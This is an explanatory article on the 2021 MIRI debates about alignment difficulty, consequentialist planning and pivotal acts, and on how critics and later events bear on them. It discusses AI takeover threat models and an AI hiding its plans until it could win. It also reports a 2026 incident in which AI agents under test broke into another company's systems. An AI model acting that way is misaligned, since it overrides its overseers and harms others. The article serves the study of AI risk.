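# The 2021 MIRI conversations on consequentialist planning and pivotal acts, and how they were received

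## What were the 2021 MIRI conversations?

The 2021 MIRI conversations are a series of written debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most of the subjects people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held them between September and November 2021 with researchers from several other organizations. They argued mostly about the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its makers intend, even once it is more capable than they are. Much of the argument was about what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, an action that the first advanced AI makes possible and that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to perform such an act would be dangerous to its makers unless they did a lot of hard work to prevent it. Richard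 Ngo, who debated him first and at greatest length on this subject, thought AI might do much of the necessary work before it became dangerous in that way.

### Participants and format

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and Soares directed in 2021. For most of its history, its staff did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI safe. It has since moved toward public argument and policy, and has announced a research agenda on AI governance and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. In a separate discussion in early September 2021, which MIRI summarizes in its index of the conversations, Yudkowsky was already calling the situation "incredibly grim", because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising research idea of his own.

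The other participants held differing views. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series' introductory page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ngo had by then joined OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, and Rohin Shah worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had recently founded, and Carl Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in the field, and Holden Karnofsky was its co-chief executive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, read the early sessions and wrote comments.

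Most of the debate took place in Discord chat channels that MIRI had set up. Soares moderated, calling breaks, suggesting topics, and occasionally asking one side to paraphrase the other. The first two sessions each lasted more than three hours, starting in late morning Yudkowsky's time and ending around midnight Ngo's time. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both positions in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording.

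Some of those corrections change the claim. Ngo had written that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected twice that he was not predicting failure no matter what people did, and they agreed to add "on our current trajectory". Ngo also wrote that it would be very hard to confine a powerful search to safe territory, and Yudkowsky asked for the wording "I don't currently see how to" instead. He was claiming that nobody yet knew how to do certain things and that too little time remained to find out. That is a weaker claim than saying those things are impossible, and refuting it takes a different argument.

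Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting (Bensinger, *2021 MIRI Conversations*). MIRI edited the logs lightly, fixing typos and a few confusing sentences, reordering some messages so that replies followed what they answered, and removing the names of people who did not want to be cited. Publication had begun by November 22, 2021, when MIRI posted an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (MIRI, 2021). The last logs came out on February 28, 2022, and MIRI announced a public question session for that week.

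The raw logs can be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky wrote in a preface that he came with guesses about where people get stuck, while Ngo came with questions, so in the early parts he appears to dodge them. He thought he had answered most of them later on. The logs are good evidence of what each person replied on a given day, but weaker evidence of anyone's considered position.

Many of the other logs, mainly those between Yudkowsky and Christiano, are about how suddenly AI will transform the world ("takeoff speed") and how soon ("timelines"). The logs relevant to planning and pivotal acts are listed below, with dates from MIRI's index. The September 25 log starts from a written statement, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, to which the others responded.

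| Date (2021) | Main participants | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| September 5 and 8 | Ngo, Yudkowsky, Soares | What a pivotal act requires; whether an AI could solve hard problems without pursuing goals in the world. Soares added notes on September 12. |
| September 14 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism helps to predict what powerful AI will be like; how governments would react to AI |
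| September 18–20 | Tallinn, Yudkowsky, Soares | How an AI might hide its plans until it could win; Soares's attempt to sharpen Ngo's criticism |
| September 25 | Ngo, with replies from Yudkowsky, Shulman and others | Whether narrow AI could surpass people in many kinds of science; training AI on tasks with limited scope |
| October 4 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Memorized patterns against general problem-solving, and which of them a pivotal act needs |
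| November 6–14 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its alignment does |

### Gradient descent, expected utility and consequentialism

The systems under discussion were mostly neural networks, and engineers do not write out by hand how a neural network solves a problem. They train it by *gradient descent*. A network contains a very large set of numbers, its parameters θ, which determine what output it gives for each input. A loss function L(θ) measures how far those outputs fall short of what the trainers want on a set of examples. At each step the training program works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and makes it:

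θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. After enough steps the network does well on the examples, but nobody has chosen the procedure it uses, and researchers can work out that procedure from the numbers only in part, if at all. Much of the debate was therefore about which procedures gradient descent would find first. On September 8, Ngo asked Yudkowsky why he expected powerful general planners to be more common than other kinds of systems among all those that would score well in training.

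*Expected utility* is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The chooser gives each possible outcome o a number U(o) for how much it wants that outcome, and estimates the probability P(o | a) of getting it after taking action a. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

with the sum running over all the outcomes, and the rule is to take the action with the highest total. An even chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, comes to 5, and so beats a certain outcome worth 4. Yudkowsky did not expect a dangerous AI to write such numbers down. He counted anything that in effect gives weight to possible futures, and spends limited resources accordingly, as an approximation to the rule.

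In the logs, Yudkowsky mostly used the looser word *consequentialism*, by which he meant selecting actions or plans by their predicted outcomes. The word's older and better-known meaning comes from moral philosophy, where it is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Yudkowsky was describing how choices get made, so a system can be consequentialist in his sense without having any moral view. A chess program that plays through possible moves and picks the one leading to the best position is consequentialist in this sense on a very small scale. He also tried other wordings on Ngo, including "navigating a path through time", and remarked that each step away from the technical idea of expected utility lost something.

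The usage goes back at least to Yudkowsky's essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, first published on November 13, 2007, according to MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, a later reposting for a reading group. The essay is about how behavior comes to suit its consequences. A male squirrel that eats a nut today is more likely to survive the winter, mate, and father young months later. Squirrels don't understand this chain of causes; they eat as they do because squirrels with other habits left fewer descendants. Natural selection can act on very long and indirect links between an act and its result, but it needs many generations and many deaths.

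An animal that learns by reinforcement, repeating whatever has brought a reward, adapts far faster than evolution alone would allow. But it has to wait for the result, which must come soon enough to learn from, so animals evolved to seek calories rather than grandchildren. An animal that could imagine consequences accurately would not have to wait. Yudkowsky called this ability consequentialist reasoning and described it as "backward chaining from goal to action".

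His example was a 1970 experiment by Dohl with chimpanzees. The experimenter puts food in a locked transparent box, the key to it in a second transparent box, the key to the second in a third, and so on through five boxes. A similar series of five boxes leads to no food. The chimpanzee then chooses between two keys, one for each series. To choose correctly, it has to start from the food and work back, and chimpanzees can learn to do this.

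Yudkowsky also warned in the essay that evolution gave animals appetites without the purpose behind them. Animals like the taste of rich food because calories used to lead to offspring, and they keep eating when food becomes plentiful. He made the same point about AI when Ngo suggested training one toward obedience. Part of his reply was that optimizing hard for one thing produces traits that went along with it during training but may not later.

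By 2021 Yudkowsky was also using the word "consequentialist" more broadly. *Thou Art Godshatter*, the sequel to the 2007 essay, had distinguished reinforcement learning from "hominid consequentialism" and placed it millions of years earlier. Fourteen years later he was willing to call a cat hunting a mouse a "baby consequentialist", because its movements end in a caught mouse even when the surroundings vary, although evolution and trial and error supply most of its skill. Ngo preferred a narrower definition, under which a consequentialist had to have problem-solving skills and use them to choose actions that achieve its own goals. This difference in definition explains some, but by no means all, of their disagreement about which systems are dangerous.

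### The question in dispute

During a break on September 5, Soares proposed a *crux*, a point that would change a person's overall view if they changed their mind about it. He asked whether systems able to carry out a pivotal act would be using their outputs to optimize the future, absent significant technical work on alignment.

A system uses its outputs to optimize the future when it chooses them for their consequences. For example, a program that writes proofs might print a proof because each line follows from the last, or it might print whatever will lead the reader to take a particular action. The text could look the same in both cases. Soares was asking which kind of system people would get if they trained one to be capable enough to perform a pivotal act and did nothing special about its other properties.

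The words "by default" matter as much, because Yudkowsky did not think the laws of intelligence forbid a safe and powerful AI. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He worried about what the first working methods would produce in the short time before someone else destroyed the world with similar ones. A counterexample to his view would therefore have to be an AI that does not plan, that people can build early, and that is strong enough to matter.

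Ngo accepted Soares's question as a crux for one pivotal act, having AI make a breakthrough in alignment research, and perhaps for a few others, but not for all. He also agreed with more of Yudkowsky's picture than the length of the debate suggests. He had opened by granting that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seems very difficult, and on September 14 he said that he and Yudkowsky both regarded a large amount of consequentialism as very dangerous. But he questioned how much this settles about the period before such systems exist. Soares restated the issue similarly that day, asking whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of greatest danger, or at least last long enough for people to study it and learn to align what comes after.

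The participants had little evidence to draw on in 2021. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they discussed repeatedly, was a year old, and ChatGPT would not be released for another year. Ngo cited GPT-3 as a system that had wide knowledge and some ability to reason but showed few signs of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that it worked by combining a great many shallow memorized patterns, and that he did not expect such systems to become true AGI just by getting larger.

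In a November 6 comment placed at the top of the first log, Yudkowsky asked that nobody summarize him as having a "main" idea, a "key" point or a "primary" argument. He asked people to write instead that he replied such and such. He explained that what he talks about depends on where the other person is stuck. In earlier years he had spent his time on whether superintelligence was possible, or whether a very intelligent AI could have goals that people would find worthless. By 2021 the people he was arguing with, many of them close to Open Philanthropy, mostly accepted that both were possible and were stuck on other points.

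Yudkowsky told Ngo that consequentialism was one of the places where they had got stuck. He had not spent much time on the idea until people began to dispute it. He compared it with his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky had talked at length about self-improving AI in that debate because Hanson doubted that AI abilities could grow quickly. Soares likewise wrote in his September 12 notes that, to Yudkowsky, the claims about consequentialism were more like obvious background facts. Ngo answered that he had stressed the idea because it kept coming up, and asked what role it played if it was not central.

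Ngo's question was fair, because a background assumption can support a conclusion even if the person who holds it finds it dull. In its summary of the first log, MIRI says that aligning an AI for a pivotal act is difficult because every such act Yudkowsky thinks could work needs a powerful process of this dangerous kind. If Ngo was right that less dangerous systems could perform a pivotal act, that argument for pessimism fails, whatever place consequentialism has in the rest of Yudkowsky's thinking.

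## Why did Yudkowsky say that survival needs a pivotal act?

At the start of the September 5 session, Ngo asked which AIs Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky replied with a forecast about the months after somebody first builds AGI, and Ngo and Yudkowsky kept returning to it over their first two sessions. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

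1. Once AGI exists and its makers can scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it. Those few can still decide not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world.
2. After that the technology spreads. Too many actors will then hold code that destroys the world if its owner turns up its intelligence, and sooner or later one of them will.
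3. Somebody therefore has to do something during the period that prevents this.
4. No act that people can carry out without AGI is enough.
5. So the first actors to build AGI must use it to perform the act, and they must align it well enough that it does not kill everyone in the process.

Yudkowsky's estimate of three months to two years was for a best case, in which people had solved many other social problems, and he did not say how he arrived at it. By turning up an AI's intelligence he meant, for example, letting its loops run longer on more chips. An operator could do this with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games by looking ahead, but not with GPT-3, which gave Yudkowsky another reason to doubt that AGI would look like GPT-3. If the first AGI can be turned up this way, a cautious company can choose not to do it, but everyone who gets the technology later must also hold back.

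Yudkowsky gave very little support for the claim that people cannot carry out a pivotal act without AGI. He said that if the act did not need superintelligence, people could go and do it now, and that as far as he could tell no such act exists. But people may fail to do something because they lack the means, as with building self-replicating nanomachines, or because they lack the will. In 2021, governments could have closed the factories that make AI chips, but none wanted to. Will can change once a danger becomes visible, so people's inaction today is poor evidence about what they will do once AGI is close. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts comes from different expectations of what governments will do then.

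### "Melt all GPUs"

To show how powerful the act would have to be, Yudkowsky gave the example of building self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and using them only to melt all GPUs (graphics processing units). Companies train and run most large AI systems on these chips.

He was not proposing to do this. He said in the same message that, among the acts that would suffice, it was not the easiest to align, because the nanosystems would have to work in the complex open world. He had in mind a different act that he thought would need less alignment work, but he did not name it because it was also outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as politically acceptable. The GPU example let him discuss both the power required and the political problem, and truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he did not plan to do it.

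This weakens his argument. Whether a pivotal act requires dangerous AI depends on how much power the easiest sufficient act needs. He has not described the act he has in mind, so readers have to take his word that it needs roughly as much power as the GPU example.

Yudkowsky told Ngo roughly how he hoped to limit the danger. He expected the first usable alignment method to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about topics the pivotal act did not require. Its operators might also limit how much it could attend to at once, raising that limit slowly and only as far as the problem demanded. He did not think these measures would make the attempt safe, even together.

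On September 14 Yudkowsky offered another measure of power, which he uses to avoid starting with an argument about pivotal acts. By this measure, an AI is powerful if it can build a nanosystem or biological system that makes two strawberries, identical down to the cells though not the molecules, and puts them on a plate. The task would not save anyone, but it is hard because it requires inventing an engineering discipline in an area where fully detailed simulations take too much compute to run in large numbers. Yudkowsky expected that the first system able to do it would also be able to end the world.

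Yudkowsky did not think an AI slightly smarter than a person could perform a pivotal act. If it could, he told Ngo, he would be trying to gather the smartest people alive to perform the act directly. He also said that if printing a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, building an AI to find the proof would obviously be the best line of research. But he could not think of any way that a proof would stop other people from building AGI.

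### Ngo's three candidates

Ngo said his intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific and, at the end of the first session, that he should think more about which ones he would defend. He offered three over the two sessions.

Richard Ngo first suggested using AI to do alignment research faster than people can. In his September 8 summary, he argued that AI would probably become very good at understanding the world, and at fairly narrow work such as this, before it became very good at seeking power. Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment would mean writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. He thought both were more dangerous than designing nanosystems, so anyone able to align an AI for alignment research should first use it for an easier pivotal act. On September 8 he also called the idea a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI that people could trust to build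 an aligned AI would have to be aligned already.

Yudkowsky's reply on whether AI can do alignment research safely depends on a ranking of tasks by danger that he mostly asserted. He also treats the research as one job that the AI does alone. If people could give an AI smaller pieces of the research and check the results, they would not need to trust it with the whole job at the start.

Ngo's next candidate was to monitor every potential AGI project well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each suspecting the other of racing in private. Yudkowsky replied that, given how countries have actually behaved in the past, this was not politically feasible. Governments might accept a weaker form of monitoring, but that would not prevent the world from ending once the know-how had spread. He also pointed out that the AI did little of the work in this plan, and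 asked why nobody was carrying it out already. (He added that nobody should try, because it would backfire.)

Yudkowsky thought monitoring would help if it worked. On September 14 he told Ngo that everyone would be vastly safer in a world where only two centralized actors could ever build AGI, although he still would not put the chance of survival above half. He objected mainly because he could not see governments bringing this about.

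The last candidate was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the world's main decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which he thought was about the worst area in which to try to align an AI. This is a good reply to a plan in which an AI writes the arguments, but it does not address the demonstrations or proofs that Ngo had also listed. If researchers show officials an AI that deceives its operators in a test, the officials may be persuaded because the deception happened and other laboratories can reproduce it, without any AI having to work out what will persuade them.

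### "Builds in doom by default"

Ngo had objected to the question's framing before he offered the candidates about monitoring and persuasion. Yudkowsky had asked what Ngo knew that made him think alignment ought to be doable, as opposed to thinking so out of ignorance. Ngo granted the point was fair, but said that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default".

He did not develop the remark, but he may have meant that the framing assumes the world will end unless somebody names an act that saves it. Anyone who cannot name one then seems to have conceded, even if they have good general reasons to expect things to go differently. Ngo had such reasons. He expected that people would first use AI of about this level to create great wealth and make scientific advances, and that by then the world would take AGI much more seriously. These expectations count for little within the framing because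 they don't identify a specific act.

Yudkowsky offered to discuss the objection if Ngo considered it a crux. He said it was probably a crux for him, because many people are optimistic because they suppose that less dangerous uses of AGI can save the world. Ngo preferred to stick to one line of discussion and agreed to work within the framing for now. Near the end of the second session, Ngo said he felt less expert in geopolitics than in how minds work, and that geopolitical claims were more sensitive to make in public. So they spent most of their time on cognition and left the assumption that makes a pivotal act necessary largely unexamined.

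### Comparing AI policy with wars and space programs

Ngo came back to it in his document of September 25, where he proposed a rough scale for what governments might do. The scale, which he called the "amount of competent power applied", combines how seriously decision-makers would have to take the risk with how powerful and competent they would have to be. He marked it with past efforts, judged mainly by what the United States put into them. From lowest to highest, these are the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the response to COVID, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station (about $75 billion), climate change, Project Apollo ($156 billion in 2019 dollars), and the world wars. He then placed three scenarios on the scale and described the results as wild speculation.

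| Scenario | Effort required, according to Ngo | Yudkowsky's comment |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI | About as much as banning chemical and biological weapons | Closer to the First World War, with credible military threats against former allies |
| The US and China enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy | About as much as the fight against climate change | No separate estimate |
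| The US and China start a joint AGI project in good faith | About as much as Project Apollo | Strange to rank this as the hardest, since the two countries could agree on it by themselves |

Yudkowsky wrote that AI is easier and more profitable to build than chemical weapons, and that people had found chemical weapons awful and saw a common interest in nobody having them. He thought an AI ban would be more like banning advanced metal-forging in every other country so that nobody could build better airplanes than the United States and China. Carl Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, which he said had little military use. He added that the ban on biological weapons had failed completely, because the Soviet Union agreed to it and then built the largest biological weapons program ever.

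But Shulman also pointed to a weak spot in the chip supply. If AGI needs far more computing power than people were using in 2021, whoever builds it will need the most advanced chips, which come from a single supply chain. Much of that chain depends on ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits and can contain more than 100,000 parts. Yudkowsky found this somewhat persuasive. On October 4 he wrote that a lock on AI chips might need only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, not the Second, though he worried that other countries would copy the supply chain. He and Shulman agreed that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world probably couldn't replace them within two years but could within ten.

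That is a long time compared with the three months to two years in the original argument. Cutting off new chips would not be enough, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an AI ban would have to cover existing GPU clusters. Still, he was now discussing a way to hold back AGI without using an AI. He had gone further in a comment on the Second World War, where he wrote that that level of effort would start to gain significant amounts of time, but he thought nobody would come near it before the world ended. So the claim that people cannot do enough without AGI was at least partly about politics.

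Ngo, by contrast, decided on reflection that he had begun the debate too optimistic about governance. He thought it likely that governments and wider society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID, and possible but unlikely that they would put in as much as they had into climate change. He concluded that even this fell short of what the scenarios required. He raised his estimate of the risk from AI, even though he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected.

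### Objections from Critch and Christiano

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, published two posts against the idea. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* he described people who argue, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, that the best or only way to reduce existential risk is to help an AGI team forcibly, even if nonviolently, shut down every other AGI project. He thought their arguments were flawed and that their conclusion harms the institutions that adopt it. He was glad that successful AI laboratories did not seem to have adopted it.

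Planning a pivotal act might do harm. If a company is known to want to disable its competitors, the competitors have a reason to hurry and to share less about safety, and governments have a reason to treat the company as a threat. This would shorten the period in which the company hoped to act. But an act can be harmful to plan and still be necessary, so to show that a pivotal act is unnecessary, Critch needed another way to reach the same end.

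Andrew Critch proposed an alternative to a single pivotal act in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He suggested that if humanity needs to turn away from a dangerous path, many people and institutions could bring that about through many separate acts. He admitted that involving more of them makes coordination harder, but he thought the process might be more practical and would involve less extreme risk-taking than a single act.

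Yudkowsky had already partly answered this in his comments on Ngo's document, where he wrote that political coordination gets harder when more countries are involved, when each has to take part more fully, and when their leaders and populations are less willing. On this view, Critch had replaced a very hard engineering problem with a political problem that may be impossible. Critch thought the political problem was more manageable, and neither of them had a precedent close enough to settle the question.

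Paul Christiano raised a more fundamental objection in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that the risk can fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal, because aligned AI systems can do several things that each make the world somewhat harder to destroy. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow quickly.

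Christiano challenged the claim that the spread of AGI is fatal in itself. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the world's defenses stay fixed, so any sufficiently capable AI can destroy it. If AI systems of similar ability are already at work throughout the economy and in computer security, the world is harder for a new system to destroy, and one careless owner may not be enough to end it. This depends on AI improving gradually enough for those other systems to be in place first. If one system gets far ahead of the rest in a few weeks, they will not be much of a defense. So the disagreement about pivotal acts is partly about takeoff speed.

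### MIRI's turn to an international halt

By 2024 MIRI was instead trying to persuade governments to stop the development of more capable AI. An outside commentary, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, describes the aim as stopping AGI research entirely. The commentator, who does not claim to speak for MIRI, adds that MIRI thinks doom is about 99% likely and knows that the plan will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience.

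An international halt addresses the same problem as a pivotal act, but it isn't one in the 2021 sense because it doesn't depend on advanced AI. Both proposals rest on the assumptions that the world ends if enough actors get the technology and that somebody has to stop them all. MIRI now thinks the governments of the major powers should do this before AGI exists, rather than the first team to build AGI doing it in the months afterward.

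The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also shows that they now have much less hope for the first team to build AGI, since "anyone" includes that team. In 2021 Yudkowsky was looking for an act that this team could perform if it did enough alignment work, though even then he told Ngo that on the current course people were "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving". If nobody can align an AGI well enough for even the easiest pivotal act, the plan that needs no AGI is better, even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

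So MIRI could have turned to governments without becoming more optimistic about them. But this turn weakens one step of the original argument. If a political halt is worth working for, it is no longer safe to assume that nothing people can do without AGI would be enough. Many states would have to agree to a halt and enforce it, so MIRI's plan now has more in common with Critch's process than with an act by a single laboratory.

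### Yudkowsky's predictions about governments

Much depends on the predictions about governments, but they took up only about twenty minutes on September 14. Yudkowsky began with the best case he could find in recent history, which was that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war. He and Ngo discussed how the two countries had done this, and how they had even installed a direct line between their leaders. Yudkowsky took this as the most that governments could achieve, and suspected that they could no longer achieve it. He thought that if Washington and Moscow did not already have a hotline, they would not be able to set one up now.

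Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was that governments would not react at all before the harm was done, much as they had failed to prepare for the mortgage crisis of 2007, though he was not sure the probability was above 50% in general. For any given government, such as that of the US or the UK, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that it would prepare no better than it had for pandemics before 2020. He said that perhaps two governments would hold a high-level discussion between two cabinet officials. If governments did react, he expected them to be remarkably incompetent in some unpredictable way, and gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration keeping hospitals from using their own COVID tests.

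Ngo replied that the pandemic could also be taken to show that governments will impose restrictions at enormous expense when they are frightened enough, as many had with lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns or even known they were an option. But he thought Ngo was describing a massive failure in whatever abstract terms made it sound encouraging, and he noted that governments had not banned the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ngo said he was not making a forecast, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be picking the pessimistic interpretations.

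MIRI writes in its index that Yudkowsky predicts governments won't prepare, coordinate or otherwise engage competently with the effects of AI. That is a firmer claim than he made in the log, and it is easier to refute.

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a series of talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This goes further than a conversation between cabinet officials, and the channel resembles the hotline that Yudkowsky thought Washington could no longer arrange with Moscow. He was probably too pessimistic on the narrow question of what rival powers can still agree to.

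It is less clear that they are acting effectively. A channel for AI incidents does not by itself limit what either country builds, just as a crisis hotline between two leaders does not remove their missiles. Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The European Union has a binding law on AI, but in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. None of this comes close to governments' effort against COVID, so Ngo's forecast has not come true so far either.

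Yudkowsky was predicting how well governments would be prepared when AGI arrived, which is hard to judge from measures that nobody has had to rely on yet. One agreement is also weak evidence against a forecast that he held at around even odds. Even if he is right about governments, it would not follow that the spread of AGI is fatal, which Christiano disputes. But if governments can enforce a halt without AGI, the case for an AI-enabled pivotal act fails.

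Ngo had also predicted in his September document that arguments about alignment would become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of AI going wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The break-in happened about ten weeks before the US–China announcement. The timing fits what Ngo expected, but it does not show that the break-in influenced either government.

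## Does the danger lie in the machine or in the plan?

A team that attempts a pivotal act needs its AI to produce a plan that works. On September 8, Ngo proposed several machines that would be very good at working out plans but have no stake in whether anyone follows them. Such machines seem to avoid the danger, since a plan is only a description of what to do. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from what the plan has to accomplish, so changing the machine that writes it removes much less of the danger than Ngo hoped.

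### Searching for high-scoring results

People had often misunderstood Yudkowsky's usual terms, so on September 5 he tried to describe the dangerous kind of thinking without them. Yudkowsky spoke of searching for inputs that go into one function, which gives a result, and then into another, which gives the result a score. Written as a formula, the task is to

find x ∈ X such that S(R(x)) ≥ t

Here X is the set of available inputs and x is one of them. R(x) is the predicted result of x, S scores that result, and t is the score that counts as good enough. In chess, x could be a move, R(x) the position a few moves later, and S a rating of that position. If the result is uncertain, the score becomes an average over the possible outcomes o, Σ P(o | x) · S(o), which is the expected utility formula in different notation.

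The formula defines a problem but not a method for solving it. One method is to try every input. Another is backward chaining, which the chimpanzees used to choose a key. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes backward chaining as one particular method. Ngo asked about a person who writes a poem line by line, perhaps looking only a few words ahead and weighing only a couple of options, yet ends up with a highly optimized poem. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search. He said that to understand why alignment is difficult, people should see that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, whatever the details of the planning.

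Ngo had also suggested on September 5 that a mind might follow rules as naturally as it pursues results. Yudkowsky replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple result can require very complicated behavior. A hunter-gatherer looks at the situation and works out what to do. A rulebook that did equally well would need a separate instruction for every situation that calls for a different action, and nobody could write or store that many. Ngo agreed. The argument explains why something that achieves hard goals usually needs to search, but a mind could still follow rules in simple surroundings, or combine a few rules with a search.

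### The cat and the outcome pump

On September 8 Ngo tried to identify which part of an animal searches for high-scoring results. He pointed out that the visual cortex does impressive work by recognizing patterns, without such a search. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that no animal is only a visual cortex. The rest of a cat has to turn the sight of a mouse into movements that catch it.

Yet someone who looked inside the cat might find hardly any searching. When a cat misses a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and next time the cat uses the changed parts without considering alternatives. Evolution had already shaped the brain through a similar but much longer process. Yudkowsky argued that the cat's many separate reactions, with no obvious search in any of them, all lead toward catching the mouse because past successes and failures adjusted them to do so. He warned that a person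 could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and fail to find it.

So replacing a search with stored reactions only moves the selection to an earlier time. The general claim is that anything that reliably achieves a hard real-world goal involves outcome-directed selection, whichever part of the system supplies it. The participants had no name for this, but we can call it the *conservation claim*, because changing the machinery moves the selection without removing it, much as a machine converts energy without destroying it.

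The cat example also shows a limit to the claim, because a skill produced by past selection may be of little use for anything else. Cats catch mice well but do not design traps. Yudkowsky said that humans do more explicit searching, which is part of why they have spaceships and cats do not. Even if selection is always present somewhere, it matters a good deal whether it happened in the past, over a narrow set of problems, or is still happening inside a machine that can turn to new ones.

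Yudkowsky's other illustration is the *outcome pump*, an imagined device that has no mind and outputs whatever actions lead to a specified result. The idea came from his unpublished story about time travel. In the story, history has to be consistent, so whatever happens inside a time loop must produce the conditions that started it. Although no one wants the builders of the time machine dead, the loop kills them, because if they had lived they would not have let the traveler go back or kept the loop open for so long. Yudkowsky told Ngo that human intelligence and evolution had not been enough examples for him to grasp optimization in general, and that he understood it once he had this one.

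He asked people to think in the same way about a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal. They should picture a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no motives that anyone could improve. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and the machine will output instructions for building them.

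The time machine example shows that a device can be dangerous without a mind, but it shows less about devices that people might build, because the time machine selects perfectly from every possible output. Ngo therefore asked why a strong search should not have limits or blind spots. Yudkowsky granted that any real AI would be weaker than the time machine, which could in effect pick winning lottery numbers before a random draw. But he said that a strong enough AI would not overlook any strategy that people can already see. Ngo clarified that he was asking why training should produce strong general planners more often than other systems that also score highly. Yudkowsky replied that some hard problems contain many subproblems, and that many kinds of search would find patterns that work across all of them before finding a separate solution for each.

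### Soares's two theses

Soares thought that some of Yudkowsky's points had not got across, and on September 12 he restated them as two theses, one headed "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He argued that saving the world seems to require a long series of clever actions, because if a short series of simple ones were enough, people could just get started. He imagined somebody handing you such a plan, for example one for founding a Silicon Valley company that brings you wealth and acclaim.

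The plan may not work. But if it succeeds almost every time anyone follows it, whatever obstacles come up, it must include ways to identify competitors and respond to them, perhaps even superhumanly good methods for analyzing them and putting pressure on their weak points. Soares described such a plan as funnelling history. A *history-funnelling plan* brings about one narrow outcome across many different circumstances. Soares found it frightening regardless of its source, because it must contain ways of getting back on course, and these don't determine which outcome it steers toward.

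Suppose a courier has to pass three junctions, and roadworks close each one independently with probability 0.2. On a fixed route, the chance of arriving is 0.8³ = 0.512. Now add one detour at each junction, which roadworks also close independently with probability 0.2. The courier gets stuck at a junction only if both ways are closed, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of passing all three rises to 0.96³, or about 0.885. Each road is still as likely to be closed as before. The courier arrives more reliably because the instructions respond to closures and steer back toward the destination, and they would work equally well whether the parcel held medicine or a bomb.

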